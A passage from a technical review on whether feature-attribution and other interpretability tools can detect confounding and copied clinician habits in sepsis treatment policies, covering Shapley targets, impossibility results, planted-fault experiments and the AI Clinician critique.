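| Chosen action (1 = treat) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the state under this policy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Value of treating minus value of withholding | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Clinicians' probability of treating | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |

All four scores are correct, but an analyst could still misread them. Frailty does not affect the treatment decision, so it would be a mistake to read the −0.20 as a reason for that decision. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the zero that frailty is irrelevant to the data, because frailty is a confounder and omitting it from the state reverses the result.

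Frailty scores zero here on both the action and the difference in value, but the two scores can differ. Suppose untreated robust patients survived 88% of the time instead of 80%. The drug would then add 10 points for the frail and only 2 for the robust, so frailty would score +0.04 on the difference but still zero on the action, since everyone should still get the drug. If untreated robust patients survived 92% of the time, the drug would harm them slightly and the policy would withhold it from them. Frailty's score would rise only to +0.06 on the difference, but to +0.50 on the action. Attribution on the action can therefore make a tiny and uncertain difference in value look decisive.

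Shapley values are linear, so a feature's score on the difference between the value of treating and the value of withholding equals its score on the first minus its score on the second. In the original example both scores are −0.20, so the result is zero. If a report on a treatment policy gives scores for only one action's value, readers can't calculate this difference.

Research on treatment effects has terms for this distinction. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) distinguishes *predictive* covariates, which determine how patients' responses to treatment differ, from *prognostic* information. In the original example, frailty is prognostic but not predictive.

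*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) draws a different distinction, between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. In its example, a self-driving car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right. The sign's direction has a Shapley value of +0.25 for the probability of turning right, but zero for the outcome, because turning left leads to an equally short route. Its value for the predicted return is −0.25, because in this small map a sign pointing right appears only at the junction farther from the destination.

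Beechey and colleagues find that earlier work often conflates these targets. They had already argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that Shapley values on a value function explain its predictions but not the agent's performance. Their outcome score measures how much the return would fall if the policy had to act without access to a feature. For frailty in world A, this score is zero because the policy would treat everyone anyway. One can measure this loss directly in a simulator, but with hospital records one has to estimate survival under the altered policy, which again requires the two conditions for recovering effects.

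Their scheme has no separate place for clinicians' choices, because an agent that learns by trial and error generates its own data. In medicine, these choices are a useful fourth target, since analysts can estimate how recorded features influenced them without knowing the treatment effect. Finding that the same features matter to both the clinicians' choices and the policy's actions does not show copying, because good clinicians and a good policy should both respond to features that change the benefit of treatment. If the drug helped only frail patients, frailty would score highly for both without any copying.

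### What attribution leaves open about the model itself

The argument so far has assumed that tools describe the model correctly, which is uncertain for feature attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. In a *complete* method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output over a reference population. A *linear* method, in the paper's sense, handles a model that is a sum of functions of single features by giving each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the patient's, have both properties.

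They asked whether a user can infer from such scores how the output would respond if one feature changed by a moderate amount. The user has to decide between two candidate behaviours, for example between an output that rises with lactate and one that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any decision rule based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

when both are measured in the worst case over the models under consideration. Random guessing achieves equality. The theorem requires that the reference population include some values outside the range of interest, and that the class of models be flexible enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second requirement.

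The proof works because the scores depend on the model's output for other, possibly very different patients. If a policy's only input is lactate, lactate's SHAP score is the recommended dose minus the average dose. Suppose such a policy recommends 0.20 micrograms for our patient, who has a lactate of 4.1. If the dose rises steeply around 4.1 but also averages 0.20 over all patients, lactate scores zero, even though a small change in lactate would change the dose. If the dose is 0.20 for every lactate between 3 and 5 but averages 0.05 over all patients, lactate scores 0.15, even though a small change in lactate would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build such a model for any chosen behaviour near the patient and any chosen score.

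Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of the inference that the theorem undermines. In a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the overall survival comparison. The same problem affects the search for features that a model should not use, because neither a large nor a small score establishes whether the output is sensitive to the feature near a given patient.

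This worst-case result does not imply that SHAP is useless on every trained network. Most attribution methods recover linear models exactly, and the slope of the output is reliable for small enough changes. SHAP also correctly does what it was designed to do, which is to divide up a gap from the average. But the failure can occur in simple models too. Bilodeau and colleagues took the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and proved that under a suitable reference population the sign of the score disagrees with the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. In their tests on standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly did about as well as guessing.

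Their remedy is to query the model directly. If a known limit $L$ applies to how fast the output can change, then $n$ random edits of a single feature within a range $\delta$ detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and without false alarms. For a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05 and $L = 1$, five edits give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features edited together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 evaluations. The guarantee suits a value function or a smoothly varying probability. It does not directly cover a policy that picks one dose out of 25, because such a policy jumps from one dose to another at a threshold, so no finite $L$ exists.

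### Causes inside and outside the computer

SHAP has more than one version, and they differ in how they fill in an input whose value is withheld. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs, "vasopressor running" and "central line in place", are each positive for half of the patients and always occur together. A policy raises the dose by one unit if the vasopressor is running and ignores the line. The *marginal* version draws values for the withheld input from all patients, regardless of the other input's value. For a patient with both, the vasopressor scores 0.5 and the line scores zero. The *conditional* version draws values only from patients who match on the input that isn't withheld. The line's value then determines the vasopressor's, and each input scores 0.25.

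Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same arithmetic to prove that a non-zero conditional score does not imply that the model depends on the feature. They recommend the marginal version because it corresponds to setting one input by hand and leaving the others alone. Beechey and colleagues note that this version evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as a running vasopressor without a central line. Janzing and colleagues still have the better argument when the question is whether a policy uses an input. The conditional version measures the information an input carries, and because treatments and measurements are closely correlated in hospital records, it can spread credit over many inputs that the policy ignores.

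Janzing and colleagues describe their approach as causal, but the causes they mean are the numbers entered into the algorithm, and the effect is the algorithm's output. They set aside the causal relations among the features in the world outside the computer. Their argument therefore supports the claim that entering a higher lactate causes a higher recommended dose, but not a claim about what lactate, or the dose, does to a patient.

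*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can rely on a variable that has no association with the target. Such a variable, called a *suppressor*, helps the model remove unrelated variation from another variable that is associated with the target. In the paper's simplest example, an input $X_1$ equals the target $Y$ minus an unrelated quantity $X_2$. The best model adds $X_1$ and $X_2$ to recover $Y$, and many popular attribution methods give $X_2$ importance although on its own it carries no information about $Y$.

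A previous vasopressor dose can play a similar role. Suppose our patient's pressure of 66 includes 10 points of support from the drug and would be 56 without it. A policy may use the dose to calculate this unaided pressure, which is a sensible use of the clinician's order and different from copying it. If her clinicians had given a smaller dose worth 5 points, her pressure would have been 61, and the policy would still have calculated 56 and made the same recommendation. But if an analyst changes the recorded dose to the smaller one and leaves the pressure at 66, the policy calculates an unaided pressure of 61. The recommendation changes, and the previous dose looks influential. In real records the dose also reflects severity, so it is rarely a pure suppressor. Still, the example shows that a policy can depend on the previous dose without copying clinicians.

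Haufe and colleagues conclude that current attribution methods cannot answer questions about confounding, because they cannot even separate features associated with the target from suppressors. They add that simple, readable models have the same problem, since the same weight means different things under different causal structures. They propose using knowledge of how the data arose.

### Whether clinical knowledge fills the gap

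This is also the natural reply to the two-worlds argument. A hospital assessing a policy always has more information than the records contain. Gottesman and colleagues treat interpretability as a fallback when numerical checks fail, and recommend asking expert clinicians whether the state omits anything important. A clinician who knows that her colleagues prefer to give the drug to frail patients can rule out world B.

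The reply is right that outside knowledge can distinguish between worlds when the data cannot. But the clinician could have ruled out world B before anyone trained a model, using the list of recorded variables and her experience of the ward. An explanation helps by giving her a more specific question. If she learns that the policy withholds the drug from patients in this state, she has a reason to ask who those patients were, and may then think of frailty.

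Knowing that a confounder exists is also not enough to determine the treatment effect. Consider a world C, in which half the patients are again frail, and clinicians treat 60% of the frail and 40% of the robust. Among the frail, survival is 40% with the drug and 55% without it. Among the robust, it is 75% with the drug and 90% without it. The treated group's survival is $0.6 \times 0.40 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.54$, and the untreated group's is $0.4 \times 0.55 + 0.6 \times 0.90 = 0.76$. The records are again identical. Everything the clinician said about frailty is true in world C, yet the drug lowers survival by 15 points, and the policy correctly withholds it. To choose between A and C, the clinician would need to know how strongly treatment followed frailty and how much frailty affected survival. Few people can supply such numbers from memory. Reviewing a sample of charts might supply them,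 but that would be new data.

Some methods build such knowledge into the explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes scores based on actively setting a feature and counting both its direct and indirect contributions to the prediction. These scores could credit severity for its influence through the previous dose. The method requires causal assumptions about the features, and it still explains the model's prediction. Applied to the policy from world A, it would give a more refined account of a value function that gets the direction of the drug's effect wrong.

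Clinical judgement has another weakness as a test for copied habits. Experts find a recommendation plausible partly because it resembles what they do, so they will tend to find a policy reasonable if it has learned a habit they share. Experts may also reject a correct explanation because the model has learned a real pattern that nobody knew about, as Haufe and colleagues point out. Haufe and colleagues consider human judgement important but not enough validation on its own.

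Outside knowledge is most useful when it concerns the treatment effect itself. If a randomised trial had shown that the drug saves lives in patients like these, an analyst could see that the learned difference in value is minus 22 points and conclude that the value function is wrong. Lyu and colleagues used pharmacology this way in their test with opposite drugs. Passing such a test does not show that a value function is right, because it may agree with the trial and still be confounded for sicker patients whom the trial excluded, or for doses that the trial never compared.

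## Experiments in which the fault was planted

Nobody knows in advance what a policy learned from real hospital records has got wrong, so an unremarkable explanation may mean that the policy is sound or that the tool missed a fault. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty with a *planted fault*, a misleading correlation that they put into the training data themselves. They then know what a tool should find and can count its hits, misses and false alarms. The two-worlds argument does not prevent this scoring, because the researchers know which of the two worlds they built.

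The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards. Most involve images or games, so their results apply to treatment policies only by analogy.

### A hospital tag on an X-ray

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer checking a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of some images. The paper tests whether explanation tools would lead her to the tag.

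They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The networks trained on hands had to sort children into five stages of bone development. They added one of three marks to the training images for one stage, pre-puberty: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. Unlike the tag and the stripes, the blur is not easy to see.

A network trained on contaminated images does not necessarily use the mark, so the researchers checked. They added the mark to images that the network had not placed in the marked class and counted how many moved into that class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every mark and every class. This check shows whether a network uses the mark and needs no explanation tool, but only someone who already suspects the mark can run it.

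They tested three families of tools. For feature attribution they used four methods that score every pixel, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the output's slope over 50 noisy copies of the image. For *concept activation* they used TCAV. The user collects images that share a concept, such as the tag or the wrist, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images. This gives a direction inside the network, and the TCAV score measures how strongly the output for a class responds to movement in that direction. TCAV therefore combines a probe with a test of whether the network uses the concept. The third family ranks training images by their estimated influence on the result for a given image. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them on a simpler linear model that imitated each network.

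They scored the attribution methods by comparing each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their index of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, and they regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. The table shows the results for images that contained the tag.

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
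|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain slope | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A useful method would score high on the faulty networks and low on the sound ones. The largest gap between the two scores is 0.21, and for the dog photographs the plain slope highlighted the tag slightly more clearly on sound networks than on faulty ones. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution can confirm a visible mark the user already suspects, but also raises false alarms. The false alarms weaken the first conclusion, because a user who sees a highlighted tag usually has no sound network for comparison.

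The engineer who suspects nothing would look at ordinary images without the tag. To simulate this, the researchers compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on such images, reasoning that she would have nothing to notice if the maps looked alike. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. The researchers conclude that none of the methods gives a warning, but this does not fit the low scores well, since a low score on their scale means that the maps differ. The fault may have caused the difference, or any two separately trained networks may produce maps this different. Comparing two sound networks would help to settle this. Still, no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the engineer would at best see a map that looked odd. With the blur, all the attribution methods did badly even when the researchers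 knew what to look for.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than attribution. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. They also tested concepts that a radiologist would think of, such as the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones, and found no statistically significant difference between faulty and sound networks. This doesn't rule out a difference, but someone who tested only these clinical concepts would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

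The influence rankings responded to all three marks, including the blur. When the test image was marked, more of the top-ranked training images were marked for a faulty network than for a normal one. But the user has to pick a marked image and then notice what the top-ranked images share. A common quality check on such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. A faulty network can pass this check because the mark appears in only one class. A sepsis policy could pass an equivalent check if the past patients who most influenced a recommendation had all received the recommended dose, even though they received it because of a habit their clinicians shared.

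Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of them had been told about possible spurious signals. Participants who had not been told gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with each of the three tools and 4 with no explanation. Those who had been told gave it 2 with TCAV, 3 with the other two tools and 4 with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues stress that without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the faulty classifier with any tool. Their ratings were a point lower with an explanation than without one, but with influence rankings the rating of a sound classifier fell by the same amount, so that drop does not show that participants had detected a fault.

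### What counterfactual alignment needs from its user

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. Its method edits an image until one classifier's score drops, then gives the edited image to other classifiers. If an edit that removes a smile also lowers an arched-eyebrow classifier's score, the two classifiers share features.

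The edits have to be realistic, since tiny, meaningless changes to pixels can also alter a classifier's output. The method therefore uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code $z_0$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $D$. It moves the code in the direction that lowers the score of the classifier under test, $f_b$:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda \frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}.$$

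It increases $\lambda$ until the score has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise. The *relative change* of another classifier is the change in its score between the rebuilt original, $D(z_0)$, and the edited image, $D(z_\lambda)$, divided by the change in the score of $f_b$. A value of 1 means that both scores fell by the same amount, and 0 means that the other classifier's score did not change.

Cohen and colleagues planted a fault by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to the output of a smile classifier. On the face they show as an example, the relative change of the eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This was an easy test, because they looked for the fault with the same eyebrow classifier they had used to create it.

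They also tested networks that had learned a fault from data, using bird photographs in which waterbirds tend to appear against water. Over 4,097 test images, the relative change of a water classifier was 0.35 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.25 for one trained to resist the correlation. The networks' AUCs were 0.69 and 0.92, respectively. The measure was therefore lower for the network with the smaller fault, but a user with only one network would not know whether 0.25 is a cause for concern.

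The method needs neither the training data nor an example of the fault, but the user must supply an autoencoder that can alter the relevant feature and a classifier for each attribute she wants to check. With many classifiers, the method can reveal links that nobody had thought to look for. Among the face classifiers, those for pointy noses and smiling shared features, although the two attributes are only weakly correlated in the training labels. Cohen and colleagues warn that a classifier used for checking may also rely on a shortcut, which can produce a misleading match or hide a real one. For a sepsis policy, the user would need a generator of realistic patient records and a classifier for each suspected influence. A classifier for the move to comfort care would be hard to train, because Ren and Liao found no label for it in the records.

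### Software that proposes the suspicions

Newer methods use language models to suggest what the fault might be. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. For each kind they made two training sets. In one, every recording of the target sound also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and in the other none did. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse when the second sound was absent. Four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut. The one for liquids, for example, had an average accuracy of 0.85 on recordings with a woman speaking and 0.58 on recordings without. The fifth, trained on dogs with clocks, did not learn it, so it served as a control.

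The software masks short stretches of a recording to find out which ones affect the classifier's output, and keeps only the tenth that affects it most. Six audio-language models describe what remains. Another language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into a few concepts, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it. For three of the four learned shortcuts, the concepts included "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the fourth, birds with wind, the software produced only "continuous sound". It produced nothing about clocks for the dog classifier, and no planted sound for any of the classifiers trained on clean data.

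Nobody had told the software what to look for, and Adebayo and colleagues' tools did poorly under that condition. But the task was easier in two ways. All the target recordings in the contaminated data contained the planted sound. And "laughter" is obviously wrong in an explanation of "applause", whereas "previous dose" looks reasonable in an explanation of a vasopressor recommendation. The scoring was also lenient about false alarms. The clean applause classifier produced "beep" and "explosion" as well as "applause", and it passed because "applause" was on the list. Bolaños and colleagues attribute the beep to music cut off abruptly, and the explosion to audio models misinterpreting the noise of clapping.

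*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds a direct test of whether a model uses a proposed pattern. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short computer check, such as whether a sentence contains a certain word. The software keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the software measures how much the classifier's output changes.

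The UNMASK experiments had no planted fault, but earlier research had already established the main biases in one of their datasets, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The word "never", for example, is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. UNMASK recovered the known biases involving negation and overlapping words. Of ten candidate patterns, it confirmed that a small language model called BERT relied on nine and a similar model called RoBERTa on six. In a separate task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, it found correlated patterns in the data but none that the model used.

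BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data but came to rely on different parts of it. By analogy, showing that a feature tracks clinicians' choices in the records does not establish that a policy trained on those records uses the feature. The rewriting step would be hard to transfer to medicine, though. A reader can judge whether a rewritten sentence still means the same thing, but to remove a vasopressor from our patient's record without changing her underlying condition, an analyst would have to know how much the drug was raising her blood pressure, which is a treatment effect.

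### Sparse autoencoders and probes

*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a test for sparse autoencoders called Spurious Correlation Removal. A classifier learns to predict a concept, such as a person's profession, from the patterns that the autoencoder finds in a language model's activations. In the training data, profession is correlated with gender. Researchers identify the patterns that encode gender, set them to zero, and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. High accuracy means that the autoencoder has separated gender from profession, so researchers can remove the information about gender without damaging the information about profession.

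*Aligned Training* compares a modified way of training autoencoders with the standard one. On the language model Pythia 160M, the modified version did better at every level of sparsity. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard training did slightly better when about 110 or fewer patterns were active at a time, and the modified version did better above that. How well a sparse autoencoder isolates a confounder therefore depends on its training and configuration. The researchers also already know that gender is the problem, so the task tests whether they can remove a known fault, not whether they can discover an unknown one.

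An autoencoder may also blend features that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) generated artificial activations from features that the researchers had defined. When one feature was positively correlated with four others, the autoencoder's patterns for those four each contained some of it. They contained a negative amount when the correlation was negative, and none when there was no correlation. The paper links such errors to a wrong setting for the number of patterns that may be active at once. In hospital records, severity and the previous dose are strongly correlated, so a pattern that an analyst labels "severe shock" could partly represent the dose that clinicians last ordered.

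*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the label itself may be ambiguous. In its example, every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that is active for all of them could represent "doctor" or "man". No training example can settle which, so one would need a sentence about a man who is not a doctor. This is a position paper, but it cites an experiment in which an autoencoder pattern associated with refusing requests was found in chat-formatted text and did not carry over to ordinary web text. To tell whether a unit in a policy represents "sick" or "on a high dose", an analyst would similarly need very sick patients whose clinicians had given them little of the drug.

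*SpurAudio* (2026) examined where in a network such correlations are found. The researchers attached simple classifiers to successive stages of two audio networks and compared their accuracy when background sounds followed the usual pattern with their accuracy when they did not. The accuracy gap was present at the first stage and grew to about 10 points at the last. This resembles a probing experiment, but it measures how much the background misleads a classifier rather than how well a probe can detect the background. If a policy's reliance on traces of care were spread across layers in the same way, removing it from a single layer would probably not be enough.

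### Finding the patients who respond to treatment

The faults so far were all in models that assign labels. A treatment policy depends on how outcomes differ between treatments. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, by Jonathan Crabbé, Alicia Curth and colleagues, tested attribution on models that estimate this difference. The researchers used real covariates but simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew which covariates affected the response to treatment. The covariates came from four datasets, including gene measurements from 9,659 cancer patients and birth data on 11,400 pairs of twins.

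In each dataset they drew three separate groups of covariates at random, each containing about a fifth of the total. The prognostic group affects the outcome equally with or without treatment. Of the two predictive groups, one affects only the outcome without treatment and the other only the outcome with it. Apart from random noise, the two possible outcomes for a patient are

$$Y(0) = \mu_{\text{prog}} + \omega\,\mu_0, \qquad Y(1) = \mu_{\text{prog}} + \omega\,\mu_1.$$

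The treatment effect is $\omega(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, because the prognostic part cancels. The number $\omega$ sets how much patients' responses to treatment differ relative to their prognosis.

Crabbé and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network to estimate the treatment effect and applied Integrated Gradients to the estimates. Their score is the share of all attribution that falls on predictive covariates. A perfect score is 1, and attribution spread evenly over all covariates would score about 0.4, since about two fifths of them are predictive.

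They began with treatment assigned at random and varied $\omega$ from 0.001 to 1. As $\omega$ decreased, attribution shifted from predictive covariates to prognostic ones, so the explanations confused prognosis with response even though there was no confounding. This matters for sepsis if doses have as little measurable effect on outcomes as Park and colleagues found. More accurate estimates did not reliably come with better explanations. When effects were weak, the network that treats the treatment as one more input gave the most accurate estimates but the worst attributions. If the true effects are close to zero, a model can achieve a small error by predicting almost no effect for anyone, without having learned who responds.

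They then introduced confounding by making the probability of treatment depend on the patient,

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\omega_\pi z(x)}},$$

where $z(x)$ is a standardised score for some characteristic. With $\omega_\pi = 0$, treatment is a coin flip. With $\omega_\pi = 2$, a patient one standard deviation above the average score gets the treatment 88% of the time, and a patient one standard deviation below it gets the treatment 12% of the time. They tried three characteristics: how much the patient would benefit, as if a doctor knew who responds; the patient's prognosis; and a covariate that affects neither.

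Attributions worsened most when the simulated doctors treated the patients who would benefit, and less when they selected patients by prognosis. Crabbé and colleagues explain that when doctors select by benefit, the patients within each treatment group are too similar on the predictive covariates for a network to learn what those covariates do. Good clinical judgement can therefore make records less informative about who benefits. Training a network to represent treated and untreated patients alike, a standard technique for handling confounding, could make the attributions much worse when doctors selected by benefit.

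The choice of tool mattered less than the choice of model, except for permutation importance. In the experiments with random treatment, it did substantially worse than SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which gave almost the same results as each other.

In all of these simulations, the networks were given every confounder. The experiment therefore shows that attribution on an estimated treatment effect can point to the wrong features even when the records contain everything needed, but it does not test hidden confounding. *Splitting the Difference* (2026) also compares importance scores with known effects in simulated data, for a tree-based estimator that people can read directly. It reports accuracy close to that of the best tree-based alternatives and much better interpretability.

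### An imitator that sees the expert's last action

The experiments whose planted fault is most like a copied habit use games and simulated machines. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained to imitate the driver, and whose input includes the dashboard, can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's recorded actions very well. But when the policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it may fail to brake for a pedestrian.

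"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" planted this fault in five tasks, two simulated control problems and three Atari games. In the control problems, one version of each policy received the expert's previous action as an extra number, and the other received random noise instead. In the Atari games, one version saw the previous action as a digit in the corner of the screen, and the other saw the unaltered image. Both versions predicted the expert's actions in held-out records with almost no error. When the policies ran, those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, seeing the previous action made the policy better at predicting the expert but worse at playing.

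de Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in a driving simulator, where another team had trained policies with and without the car's recent path. The policy with the path predicted the driver better but had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4 for the policy without it, although both figures varied widely. Developers of a cloned sepsis policy can measure its accuracy on held-out patients, and this evidence suggests that good accuracy would not rule out the fault.

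To find the fault, de Haan and colleagues searched for the inputs that really cause the expert's actions. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, or 16,384 for a task with 14 inputs. They trained a single network to cover all of them. At each training step, a random mask $G$ of ones and zeros hides some of the inputs $X$, and the network receives both the masked inputs and the mask:

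$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G).$$

Afterwards, any choice of mask gives a policy that ignores the inputs the mask hides. A policy that uses the previous action fits the records very well, so the records alone cannot reliably identify the right mask. The researchers therefore intervened in one of two ways.

They could choose among the masks either by running the policies or by asking the expert. In the first method, each run used one mask and earned some reward, and a linear model estimated how much each input contributed to the reward. In later runs, they favoured the masks for which this model predicted high reward. In the second method, they collected the situations in which the masked policies disagreed most, asked what the expert would do there, and favoured the masks whose policies matched the expert's answers.

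In the two control problems, running the policies and asking the expert both identified the true causes, and running the policies took only tens of attempts. In the Atari games, running the policies helped in all three cases, but asking the expert did not work. The method needs inputs that separate the causes from everything else. When the researchers replaced the inputs of one control problem with mixtures of the originals, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for running the policies and from −140 to −165 for asking the expert.

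A hospital can't run half-tested policies on patients, but it could ask clinicians what they would do. It could train one policy that sees the previous vasopressor dose and one that doesn't, then ask clinicians what they would give for the charts on which the two disagree most. Their answers would add information that the records lack, but the method would identify the causes of clinicians' choices, and the previous dose is often one of them. Unlike a brake light, which doesn't affect when a driver brakes, the rate at which norepinephrine is already running affects what a clinician gives next. In those cases, the method would correctly keep the previous dose as an input, and we still wouldn't know whether the resulting recommendations help patients.

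In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues present a later method that needs neither an expert to question nor a reward. They instead choose the state in which the system starts, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never hides an input that truly influences the expert. They demonstrated it on two simulated control systems, but nobody can choose the state in which a patient arrives at a hospital. The confusion also occurs outside cloning. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a model learned the wrong reward from people's comparisons of behaviour, even with many comparisons.

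### A clinician's habit in a treatment policy

None of these experiments planted a clinician's habit in a treatment policy and then tested whether an explanation tool could find it. Crabbé and colleagues came closest by simulating doctors who chose treatments by a covariate that affected neither prognosis nor response, which is a pure habit. But their score counts only the attribution given to predictive covariates, so it does not show how much went to the covariate behind the habit. They also explained estimated treatment effects rather than a policy's recommendations.

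Researchers could combine the existing methods into such a test by taking the states of real patients and simulating both the doses and the outcomes. In one set of records, the simulated clinicians would give extra fluid on night shifts although the extra fluid does nothing for patients. In another, they would ignore the shift. In a third, they would give extra fluid at night and it would help. The third set is needed because a tool that highlights the night shift equally in the first and third sets cannot distinguish a habit from a sound rule.

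The researchers would then train policies on each set and change the recorded shift to see which policies use it, much as Adebayo and colleagues added tags to images. A cloned policy should copy the night rule from the first set. A policy trained by Q-learning might not, because the extra fluid earns no reward in that set. Finally, people who know nothing about the habit would examine the policies with explanation tools.

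The results with tags and blurs suggest that some of these people would find a habit tied to the night shift if told to check the shift, and that fewer would find it unprompted. A habit tied to the previous dose would probably be harder to notice, because clinicians expect a policy to use that input.

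## Explaining sepsis treatment policies after training

Policies learned from real hospital records have no deliberately planted fault to check an explanation against, so an auditor must interpret the explanation using the policy's data and training. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system whose four-hour windows most later work adopted, shows how hard this is. Its developers published an explanation of the policy, another group criticized it, and the developers replied.

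### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, looked for better doses of fluid and vasopressor than clinicians were giving. They used 17,083 intensive care admissions from an older edition of the Boston database and described each four-hour window by 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the windows into 750 groups of similar patients, and the group number became the state. The policy therefore doesn't take lactate or blood pressure values as direct inputs, and a higher lactate can change its recommendation only by moving the patient into a different group.

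For each state and each of the 25 combinations of doses, the developers counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, survived or died, and used the counts to estimate transition probabilities. They then used policy iteration, which starts from an arbitrary policy and keeps replacing actions with better ones until no replacement would improve the policy under those probabilities. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings, scored the resulting policies by weighted importance sampling, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit.

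The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. On a second set of 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals, the chosen policy had a median score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians had given them 17% of the time. The same model was later the basis for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations.

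### The importance plots

The developers fitted random forests to show what the policy relied on. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data, and its prediction is the one most trees make. Some forests used the patient's variables to predict whether clinicians had given any dose of a drug, and others used them to predict whether the policy would. The developers ranked the variables by their importance to each forest. They concluded that the policy's decisions were clinically interpretable and relied mainly on sensible clinical and biological measurements.

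Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, called this analysis misleading at best. They argued that the plots show only which variables drive disagreements between the policy and the clinicians, and that a ranking of variables across all patients cannot explain a recommendation for one patient. They also thought the plots for clinicians and for the policy should be nearly identical, and that any difference came from randomness in the forests.

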